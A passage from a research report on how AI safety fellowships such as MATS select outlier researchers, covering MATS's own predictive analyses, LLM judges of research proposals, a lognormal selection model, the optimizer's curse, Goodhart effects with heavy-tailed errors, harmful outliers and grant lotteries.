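The most direct evidence is for olympiad results in mathematics and informatics, which Agarwal and colleagues linked to major prizes won decades later. Researchers have also linked reviewers' scores to papers in the top 0.1 percent, but the reviewers were mostly judging people who already had a record. This report has no comparable evidence for structured interviews, work samples, ability tests or college grades, which researchers have tested only as predictors of ordinary success.

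A program that relies on these methods to find outliers assumes that whatever predicts good work also predicts exceptional work. IMO scores do predict both papers and Fields Medals, but the assumption may not hold in other fields. Two thirds of the chemistry Olympiad's top scorers earned a PhD, yet almost none of its medalists have won a major prize.

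## What AI safety fellowships' own records show about prediction

Studies of hiring and doctoral programs provide only indirect evidence of how well an AI safety fellowship selects people. In May 2026, MATS produced 31 short analyses of its own records from its sixth to tenth cohorts (MATS, 2026). They compare what applicants submitted with whom mentors chose, how mentors later rated the fellows, and what the fellows later published. MATS wanted to learn from the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, before designing admissions for the eleventh.

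The analyses need careful reading. They have no named author, and their notes mention the instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did much of the work. Several of the written conclusions also don't match the tables next to them.

### How MATS scored applicants

In the tenth cohort, a language model's grades largely determined which applicants became finalists, and mentors chose among those. About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track. For them, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula that combined the grades into one score from 0 to 4:

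composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the grade for technical execution came from machine learning engineering, 30 percent from software engineering and 20 percent from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had chosen, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

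The discount for distant research can be large. An applicant with a grade of 4 for research and 3 for everything else gets a composite of 3.5 if the research is directly relevant and 2.7 if it is distant. The average finalist had about 2.5, so an outstanding physicist who is new to AI could look only slightly better than the average finalist. The discount makes sense for a program that wants a finished project in three months, but it is riskier for one that wants outliers, because they may come from any field.

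### Predicting whom mentors choose

MATS first used the AUC to measure how well the composite predicted which applicants would appear on at least one mentor's ranked list. Mentors ranked 147 of the 791 finalists in the empirical track. Across all pairs of one ranked and one unranked finalist, the ranked finalist had the higher composite about 68 percent of the time, for an AUC of 0.68. Across all 1,683 applicants in the track, the AUC was 0.82.

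The higher figure is mostly circular because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants reached the mentors, and mentors could rank only those applicants. Nearly everyone in the top fifth by composite became a finalist, compared with 16 percent of the bottom fifth, and some of those lower-scoring finalists probably got in by special routes that bypass the score. The 0.68 is a fairer test, but it measures only how far a language model's grades agree with mentors' choices.

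MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of the finalists into tenths. Combining neighboring tenths gives a steady slope.

| Finalists, by composite | Number | Ranked by a mentor | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 117 | 15 | 13% |
| Second fifth | 118 | 18 | 15% |
| Middle fifth | 114 | 25 | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 111 | 30 | 27% |
| Top fifth | 115 | 42 | 37% |

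MATS concluded that mentors almost never rank low-scoring finalists, and recommended a cutoff at about the 30th or 40th percentile. Its own figures contradict that conclusion. The bottom 30 percent of the finalists included 32 of the 130 people mentors ranked, so even a cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about a quarter of them. Mentors ranked only 1 of 62 finalists in the fourth decile from the bottom but 17 of 56 in the third, a difference too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that many of the lowest scorers became finalists because someone had already noticed a strength that the rubrics missed.

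MATS then looked for information that would improve on the composite, but its *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports no clear improvement. The largest gain came from the first part of a research-taste test, which raised the AUC from 0.625 to 0.676 among the finalists who took it, though the margin of error just included no gain. The coding test added 0.01, and a count of the applicant's AI safety activities added nothing.

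In the taste test, applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 percent of the 55 people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of the 50 whose answers fell below them. Scores barely correlated with the composite (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the rubrics don't. But MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI, and their average score of 64.2 nearly matched the 64.4 of the group that exceeded expectations. That group could therefore also include people whose AI misuse went undetected.

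### Predicting how mentors rate fellows

Mentors' choices matter only if the people they choose do good work. MATS had no mentor ratings for the tenth cohort when it did the analysis, because that cohort had just begun. In earlier cohorts, mentors rated each fellow's skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission.

The best-known finding concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores predicted admission to the program's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among the fellows, the scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS took this as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants.

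Range restriction can weaken this correlation, and can even make a useless test look harmful, because applicants admitted despite poor coding scores had other strengths. For example, suppose a program admits 10 percent of applicants, and its criteria other than coding have a combined validity of 0.40 and are unrelated to coding skill. Suppose also that the coding test gets enough weight to predict admission with an AUC of 0.73, the average for the three cohorts.

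| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Correlation with performance among those admitted |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |

The three cohorts together give a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14 in either direction. Under these assumptions, the test's validity could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2 but is unlikely to be as high as 0.3, which supports giving the test less weight. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores also got lower ratings for mission alignment (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if MATS had accepted some less committed people because they could code.

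MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that all the application features together explained 8 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort (57 fellows), 34 percent in the eighth (67) and 26 percent in the ninth (55). In its overview, MATS gives the figure as "at most ~25%", which two of the three results exceed.

All three results are probably too high, because MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people. Nine random features would explain about 14 percent of the variance among 67 people and 17 percent among 55. If the models for the eighth and ninth cohorts had nine features, as MATS's description suggests, the usual correction lowers their results from 34 to about 23 percent and from 26 to about 12 percent. The seventh cohort's model had fewer features, and the correction lowers its result to almost zero.

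Even so, explaining 12 to 23 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 to 0.48, which is about as predictive as a structured interview. MATS also measured this among people it had already selected, which makes most predictors look weaker than they are. But mentors had often chosen the fellows they rated, so a good impression from the application may have influenced the rating.

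MATS concluded that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If true, this would be a serious problem for a program looking for outliers, but MATS inferred it from the overall fit and did not test it. A score can explain little of the variation among ordinary fellows and still pick out the best one, or explain much of that variation and miss the best one.

There were two smaller tests of the newer scoring system. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes an attempt to apply part of the tenth cohort's language-model grading to old résumés. Those grades explained about 5 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings, compared with 17 percent for the centralized review MATS used for the ninth cohort. MATS considers the comparison unfair because it left out most of the new rubric. The other test used a five-hour engineering exercise that Anthropic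 and OpenAI ran for some of the finalists. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the scores of the 87 people who completed the exercise. The exercise is a useful check because it was designed independently of MATS's rubrics, but the 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, and the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26.

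The ratings are a rough measure. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the four ratings, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.5 between any two. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. Capable people may also be good at several things, and the data can't separate the two explanations. MATS keeps a second set of scores on its fellows, and these correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings, so no application form could predict both well.

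### Why these outcomes cannot reveal outliers

Mentors rate fellows out of ten. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 for the sixth to ninth cohorts, with 22 to 40 percent of fellows rated 8 or above. Because the scale stops at ten, a fellow who eventually has a hundred times the median fellow's impact can get a rating at most about 1.4 times the median, and will share the upper end of the scale with the many others rated 8 or above. Anything that predicts these ratings therefore mostly predicts which fellows will be good rather than adequate.

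The scale could also hide a real improvement in selection. MATS noted that ratings barely changed when its admissions process did, and inferred that the applicant pool limits quality more than the process does. But if mentors judge fellows against their peers, or expect more each year, the average will stay near seven even if the fellows get better.

Publication output has no upper limit, but MATS reduced it to whether a fellow had published anything after the program. A fellow with one obscure paper counts the same as one who founded a new line of research. In one half of the sixth cohort, 31 of 33 fellows had published something, so the measure could hardly distinguish among them. In the ninth cohort, which had had only about six months to publish, 12 of 87 fellows had done so.

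MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for this outcome in four groups of 21 to 87 fellows. These are in-sample figures, from models that MATS tested on the same people it had fitted them to, so being higher than the composite's 0.68 doesn't show that they predict better. MATS warns that the figures are probably optimistic, which understates the problem. In the largest group, where the reported AUC is 0.75, 13 of 87 fellows had a publication in the data used for the model. An ordinary regression on a group like that would typically reach an in-sample AUC above 0.7 even if its seven to nine features were pure noise. Reviewers' grades for applicants' earlier publications contributed most to the predictions, which is plausible because people who have published before are likely to publish again.

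MATS's publication records include citation counts, so MATS could check how concentrated citations are among its alumni and whether their applications gave any sign of who would be cited most. The answer would be imprecise, because MATS has mentors' ratings for 370 fellows in four cohorts, and the top 1 percent of 370 is about four people. An AUC of 0.70 based on four outliers would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so MATS couldn't distinguish it from guessing. MATS would need results from many more cohorts, or from several programs together, and would have to wait years to recognize the most important work.

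### A researcher's first impressions of 60 newcomers

The only evidence here that concerns the very best people comes from an appendix to a blog post, *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023). Chan argued in the post that people give up on AI safety too easily after a rejection. Reviewers often have very little information. First-round reviewers for the AI doctoral program at the University of California, Berkeley, were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Interview performance depends on nerves, the time of day and whether a candidate has recently solved a similar problem. New researchers also tend to start with poor ideas and improve with practice, so their early ideas may reveal little about their eventual judgment.

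OpenAI had twice rejected Chan for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who was running an AI evaluations project when the post appeared, described a failed research internship and a period when an AI lab had discussed firing her. Barnes had since hired people as well, and wrote that managers usually want to know how fast someone will grow, which is even harder to judge than current skill. These stories show that evaluators miss some good people, but we can't estimate how often from them, because people who were rejected and then did poorly had no reason to contribute.

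In the appendix, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety at the time. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed then, from memory, and how promising they seemed now. The average change was 0.05 points, and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37.

An average change near zero means the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but they could still have ranked people in the wrong order. The correlation between the early and later ratings would show how well the rankings matched, but the researcher did not report it, and it depends on how spread out the ratings were. It would be 0.58 if both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, but only 0.06 if both had a standard deviation of 1. The researcher mentioned that most ratings fell between 5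 and 8, which is compatible with either.

The two people with the highest final ratings were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that a single meeting was a poor way to identify great people early. But two cases are weak evidence. If early and later ratings had a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the top two out of 60 would still have started below average about one time in five, compared with three times in four if there were no correlation.

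The early ratings were also guesses, made years later, about first impressions. Someone who knows how a career turned out may wrongly remember having predicted it, which would make first impressions look more accurate than they were. The later ratings are opinions too, based partly on online searches, and they measure promise instead of results.

### Language models as judges of promise

MATS already uses a language model to grade applications, so it would help to know whether such models can recognize promising research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety projects. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and the models had to pick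 the proposal that researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time. The others scored at least 41 percent, and almost all were close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would score 77 percent. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and each model worked alone.

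Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, even though the rubric told them not to. Application forms ask everyone the same questions, so a model that grades the answers could easily favor applicants who keep closely to the question over those with more original ideas.

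When human researchers scored proposals on their own, other researchers agreed with their preferences only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68 percent only after discussion and for judgments made with strong confidence. The 77 percent estimate applies to pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Proposals from real applicants may vary more than proposals from a single model, which would make them easier to tell apart. Still, a mentor who judges an applicant's proposal without discussing it may reach a judgment that another mentor would not share.

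Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems and compared how well they chose experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best expert to reach the same score. Models do worse on work without a clear score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts on the same kind of question.

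An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench*, came closer to testing whether models can predict impact. It asked them which of two papers would gain citations faster, and the leading models of the time did badly. All of these benchmarks concern ideas, proposals or papers, but a fellowship has to judge people who have yet to produce most of their important ideas. MATS mainly uses its language model to grade the skills and experience in an application. A model could do that accurately and still be no better than chance at picking the applicants who will accomplish the most.

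## What a weak signal is worth when outcomes are heavy-tailed

The best single hiring methods have a correlation of about 0.4 with job performance, and MATS's applications may predict mentors' ratings about as well. A score that predicted eventual impact equally well would leave 84 percent of the variation in impact between people unexplained. It could still be worth a lot to a program that admits one applicant in twenty, depending on how unequal impact is.

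### A model of selection

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. Their eventual impact is lognormal with spread σ. Their selection scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of impact. The program admits everyone above a cutoff, z, which is 1.645 for the top 5 percent. We can calculate the average impact of those admitted in three steps.

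1. An applicant who scores one standard deviation higher has, on average, a log impact that is rσ higher. Expected impact is therefore proportional to e^(rσs) for an applicant with score s.
2. The number of applicants with score s is proportional to e^(−s²/2). Multiplying the two gives their total impact, which is proportional to e^(−(s−rσ)²/2). This is the bell curve of scores moved rσ to the right, the same shift that produced the top-share formula.
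3. The share of the pool's total impact that lies above the cutoff is then Φ(rσ − z). The people above the cutoff are a fraction p of the pool, so their average impact is Φ(rσ − z)/p times the pool's average.

With σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, rσ − z is −0.895, and 18.5 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The 50 fellows therefore account for 18.5 percent of the pool's impact, and their average impact is 3.7 times the pool average. The table gives this multiple for other values.

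| Validity (r) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.8 |

A weak score can be worth more in a very unequal field than a strong score in a more equal one. Only the product of the score's validity (r) and the spread of outcomes (σ) matters, so a validity of 0.3 with σ = 1.5 is worth as much as a validity of 0.9 with σ = 0.5. If impact in AI safety were as unequal as physicists' career citations (σ = 0.87), selecting people on a score with a validity of 0.4 would nearly double their average impact.

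The product rσ is also the spread of the best possible forecasts, so it measures predicted inequality. With σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the top 1 percent of people hold 20 percent of realized impact, but the 1 percent with the highest forecasts hold only 6 percent of predicted impact. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* makes the same general point that future output is usually less heavy-tailed than past output would suggest. Daniel and Todd add that a valid predictor does not guarantee unequal forecasts. If ability added a little to heavy-tailed luck instead of multiplying it, forecasts would hardly differ even though results would be very unequal.

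A program that doesn't know σ can average the multiple over plausible values of σ. If σ seems equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and r is 0.5, the expected multiple is about 2.7. Daniel and Todd likewise advise people who are unsure to lean toward acting as if forecasts were heavy-tailed, but not all the way.

### Why the program still misses most of the best people

At σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, a program can select applicants whose average impact is 3.7 times the pool's and still reject most of the true top 1 percent. The applicants it rejects account for 81 percent of the pool's total impact.

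| Share admitted | Average impact, compared with the pool | Share of the pool's total impact | Share of the true top 1% admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 times | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 3.0 times | 30% | 52% |
| 5% | 3.7 times | 19% | 36% |
| 1% | 5.7 times | 6% | 13% |

Of the ten applicants who will have the most impact, a program with 50 places admits between three and four on average. About 7 percent of its fellows are therefore in the top 1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent of the people it rejects. A fellow is about eleven times as likely as a rejected applicant to be in the top 1 percent, but there are nineteen times as many rejected applicants, so most of the top ten are among them. The fact that a program rejected most of a field's stars is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it selects badly.

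*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why the highest scorers on one measure are rarely the best on another. If wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were unrelated, most of the few people four standard deviations above average in intelligence would be about average in conscientiousness. Many more people would be three standard deviations above average in intelligence, so some of them would also be exceptionally conscientious, and the richest person would probably come from that larger group.

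In the model, the applicant with the highest score among 1,000 has only about a 4 percent chance of having the most impact. The applicant who will have the most impact typically ranks around 50th by score and has slightly less than an even chance of admission. The highest scorer is still the best choice, because the program cannot tell which of the lower scorers will do better.

### Expected impact and the chance of an outlier

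In this model, a program looking for outliers and a cautious program would admit the same 50 people. A higher score raises an applicant's expected impact, expected log impact and chance of passing any threshold, so ranking applicants by any of these gives the same order. The two programs would choose differently only if some applicants' future impact were more uncertain than others'.

Suppose a program can forecast the median and spread of each applicant's impact. Carla and David have the same median, and therefore the same expected log impact, but David's spread is much wider. Elena has the same spread as Carla and a higher median.

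| | Carla | David | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median impact | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Spread of log impact | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected impact | 11 | 31 | 40 |
| Chance of at least 5 units | 92% | 68% | almost 100% |
| Chance of more than 100 units | almost 0 | 6% | 2% |

A program that wants reliable work should take Carla over David. David is better for expected impact and for the chance of an outlier. For a lognormal forecast with median m and spread s, expected impact is m × e^(s²/2), so more uncertainty raises expected impact if the median stays the same. This is because David's impact can at worst fall close to zero but can also turn out many times higher than the median.

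The two goals lead to different choices between David and Elena. Elena has the higher expected impact, but David is more than three times as likely to pass 100 units. A candidate with a spread of 0.5 has a higher expected impact than David if their median exceeds about 27, but needs a median of about 46 to match his chance of passing 100.

A program that values every unit of impact equally should take Elena. Expected impact already includes the chance of an extreme result and weights that chance by the size of the result. Maximizing the chance of passing 100 units makes sense only if something important happens at that threshold, because it treats 99 units as a failure and 1,000 as no better than 101.

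### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who takes the highest forecast among applicants like these at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and the reason is that the option with the highest estimate has probably benefited from a favorable error. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so it overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average overstatement is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

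Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their *Correction* (2007), they attributed the mistake to a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the original figure of 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

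In the selection model with σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5, a program that treated its scores as perfect forecasts would expect its fellows to average 8.8 times the pool's mean impact, but they would actually average 3.7 times. A funder who relied on the first figure could pay more than twice what the fellows' work was worth.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The program moves each estimate toward the average for similar applicants, moving less reliable ones further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions an article its author co-wrote that used a similar method and came out a year after Smith and Winkler's.

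This adjustment lowers expectations without changing the ranking if every score is equally reliable, but it can reverse the ranking if reliability varies. Suppose mentors rate 500 applicants from a field they know well with a validity of 0.5, and 500 from unfamiliar fields with a validity of 0.3. Both groups are equally good, and each rating equals the person's true log impact plus a random error. If the program takes the 50 highest ratings, 44 of the places go to people from unfamiliar fields, because larger errors produce more extreme ratings. If it instead ranks people by expected impact, with σ = 1.5, people from the familiar field get 38 of the places.

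*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same effect in a model where a decision-maker chooses candidates by expected quality. Candidates with noisier assessments look more alike once the decision-maker allows for the noise. The mentors' uncertainty about the unfamiliar applicants therefore differs from the uncertainty about David. His forecast had the same median as Carla's, so the extra spread could only raise his expected impact. A vague assessment also widens the range of possible outcomes, but it pulls a high scorer's forecast toward the average, which usually matters more. An outstanding physicist whom nobody on the committee can judge will rarely have one of the best forecasts until the committee learns more.

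### Whether the score works at the top

The model assumes that a score separates the best applicants from the merely good as well as it separates the good from the poor. Comparing the ordinary score with two that violate this assumption in opposite ways shows how much the results depend on it. Each score is used to fill the same 50 places, with σ = 1.5.

| What the score can do | Validity | Average impact, compared with the pool | Share of the true top 1% admitted |
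|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the better half from the worse half perfectly, and nothing more | 0.80 | 1.9 times | 10% |
| Work equally well throughout, as in the model | 0.50 | 3.7 times | 36% |
| Identify the top 1% perfectly, and nothing more | 0.27 | 4.7 times | 100% |

Ranking the scores from highest to lowest validity puts the least valuable first and the most valuable last. The model's numbers therefore apply to a real fellowship only if the fellowship's score still predicts outcomes among the best applicants.

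The mathematics Olympiad allows a rough test of the model, because Agarwal and Gaule measured both ordinary and extreme success. They estimated that one extra standard deviation of score goes with 59 percent more citations, about 110 percent more congress invitations and about 165 percent more Fields Medals. With r = 0.4 and σ = 1.15, values chosen to fit the first two estimates, the model predicts 58, 107 and 127 percent. Only the Fields Medal prediction tests the model, and with about nine medalists, the difference between 127 and 165 percent could easily be chance. Many chemistry Olympiad participants became scientists but almost none won major prizes, so that contest looks more like the first row of the table.

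### When the errors are heavy-tailed

Another assumption is that the errors in the scores follow a bell curve, which makes enormous errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is about language models trained to earn an imperfect reward, but two of its theorems apply to any selection above a cutoff when the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the errors have light tails, like a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the cutoff keeps rising as the cutoff rises. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, average quality above the cutoff eventually falls back to that of the whole pool.

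A very high score can come from exceptional quality or from an exceptional error. When huge errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, nearly everyone with an extreme score has it because of error. This can still happen when impact is heavy-tailed if evaluators misjudge people by a multiple, such as rating someone's impact at ten times its true value. Errors of that kind add to the logarithm of impact, which follows a bell curve in the model and so has a light tail.

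A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* argued instead that ordinary errors hardly matter when true quality is heavy-tailed. If the best option is ten standard deviations better than the average, a normally distributed error of about one standard deviation cannot hide it. This argument holds when the typical error stays the same size however good the option is, as it might when someone judges finished research. But a person's future impact is hard to guess even to within a factor of ten.

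A few bad scores are enough to cause trouble. Suppose that the top 20 scores among the 1,000 applicants are unrelated to ability, perhaps because an AI system wrote the answers, and that these 20 applicants have the same average impact as the whole pool. The other 980 follow the model with σ = 1.5 and r = 0.5.

| Places | Average impact with ordinary errors only | Average impact with 20 inflated scores |
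|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 3.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 3.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 30 | 4.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 5.7 times | 1.0 times |

The most selective program does no better than a lottery, because all ten of its places go to people with inflated scores. The 2 percent assumption is not extreme, since MATS flagged 6 percent of its research-taste test takers for misusing AI.

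How selective a program can safely be depends on the tails of both quality and error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers the case where quality has a fixed maximum and errors follow a power law. By its rule of thumb, choosing fewer than the top 49 percent could be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.9 between signal and quality, and safely choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. When quality also follows a power law, a program can be much more selective before this problem appears. In one example, it appeared only at about the top one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb would have put it at about one in 256.

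In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. They found that the tail of the errors determines whether stricter selection eventually backfires, while the correlation affects how soon. In simulations with the heaviest-tailed errors, results got worse beyond some point at all six correlations they tried. With errors only slightly heavier-tailed than a bell curve, results were still improving at 512 candidates. On real AI-written answers, failures were rare, and all involved computer code. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also concludes that picking the best of a limited number avoids the most severe failure when tails are only moderately heavy.

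Slightly heavy tails therefore pose little danger to a program that admits one applicant in twenty. Gross errors, such as a faked work sample or a reference for someone else's work, are a greater danger, which grows as the program becomes more selective.

### Harmful outliers

Researchers can do harm, but the model leaves this out because a lognormal quantity is never negative. A gifted fellow might later help a company build dangerous systems faster, or persuade the field to rely on a safety method that doesn't work. If the ability that makes someone influential also makes their mistakes influential, the distribution of impact has a long tail on both sides.

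Selecting by a score that measures the size of a person's influence but not its direction multiplies benefits and harms by the same factor. Suppose 80 percent of applicants do good, 20 percent do harm, and the average harm is five times the average benefit. The pool then produces 100 units of harm for every 80 units of benefit. With r = 0.5 and σ = 1.5, admitting the top 5 percent by score makes a program's average net harm 3.7 times what it would be with random admission.

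Harmful outliers also remove the automatic advantage of applicants whose impact is uncertain. David's extra 20 units of expected impact came from a distribution with a long upper tail and a floor at zero. If his possible harms were as large and as likely as his possible benefits, more uncertainty would add nothing to his expected impact.

The worst case is when evaluators overrate harmful people the most. Gui and colleagues showed that even bell-curve errors can then make selection worse than a random choice, if the errors vary most among the worst candidates. In one of their simulations where strict selection backfired, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage can be unlimited even if errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. A tail of errors that gets heavier as quality falls is enough, because the very highest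 scores then come mostly from terrible candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined other links between quality and error. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more, selection keeps helping even if the two are correlated. But in an example where large errors go mostly to low-quality candidates, stricter selection drives the average quality of those selected down to its minimum. Counterintuitively, that average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

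A few such people can spoil a cohort. Suppose the median applicant contributes 1 unit, σ is 1.5 and r is 0.5, but five of the 1,000 applicants are charming enough to get the highest scores and will each do 100 units of harm. The 50 fellows then have a total net impact of about 30 units, compared with about 130 for 50 people chosen by lottery. Raising the score's validity for everyone else from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the total to about 300. Excluding the five without improving the score would increase it to about 570.

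## Selection rules a fellowship could use

After scoring its applicants, a fellowship needs a rule for using the scores to award places. The examples here use the previous section's selection model, with 1,000 applicants, 50 places, a sigma of 1.5 and a validity of 0.5.

### Strict ranking by score

The simplest rule is to average each applicant's scores and admit the highest scorers until the places are filled. In the model, fellows chosen this way have 3.7 times the pool's average impact, and no other way of filling 50 places from the same scores does better.

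*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tests whether average scores remain useful below an acceptance line. Wang took 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones it should have taken if it had accepted 10 percent more papers each year, judging by citations over two years. The rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw from the rejected pool. With only 1 percent more papers accepted, the gain was 10.7 points. The results leave out the 30 percent of rejected papers whose citations Wang could not trace.

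Ranking is least reliable near the cutoff. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated drawing different reviewers for 2,705 grant applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59 percent would sometimes have lost. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take 100 or more reviewers to detect small differences in average scores reliably. This unreliability is hard on the person ranked 51st for 50 places, but the program loses very little, because the people ranked 50th and 51st have almost the same expected impact.

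A larger problem arises when different people score different applicants, because an applicant can then lose a place by being assigned a harsh reviewer. Heyard and colleagues correct for this by estimating how strict each panel member is. A fellowship could do the same if its mentors score enough of the same applicants.

### A lottery above a minimum bar

Some funders use reviewers only to decide which applications are good enough, and then draw lots. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried this in a program for risky research ideas, with grants of up to €120,000. In the first such round, in 2017, it shortlisted 119 of 594 applications, and a jury agreed on 17 to fund directly. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that the foundation then put all the fundable applications into a drum, including the jury's choices, and drew another 17 winners.

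Women submitted one in six of the winning proposals before the lottery and one in four afterward. Sixty percent of grantees published something, whether the jury or the lottery had picked them, and the foundation concluded that fairness had not reduced quality. But the share of grantees who published anything can't show whether the jury was better at finding exceptional projects.

The British Academy has used a lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60 percent of applicants pass the quality bar. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and a larger share of awards went to Asian and Black researchers. The academy had hoped to reduce its assessors' workload, but they now have far more applications to check. It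 does not yet know how the research turned out.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when proposals near the funding line are too similar to separate. Heyard and colleagues estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal and enter a proposal in the lottery if its range crosses the line. They applied the method to fellowships for recent PhDs, where five panels had 32 places to fill. It would have filled 27 by rank and drawn the other five from ten proposals. Two of the panels needed no lottery. The foundation later adopted the method more widely, and some panel members worried about how many proposals would end up in the lottery. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) concluded that these worries were largely unfounded.

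In the selection model, the cost of a lottery depends almost entirely on how far down the ranking it reaches.

| How the program fills its 50 places | Average impact, compared with the pool |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 3.7 times |
| The top 30 by rank, then 20 by lot from the next 40 | 3.6 times |
| By lot from the top 100 | 3.0 times |
| By lot from the top 200 | 2.3 times |
| By lot from the top 600 | 1.4 times |

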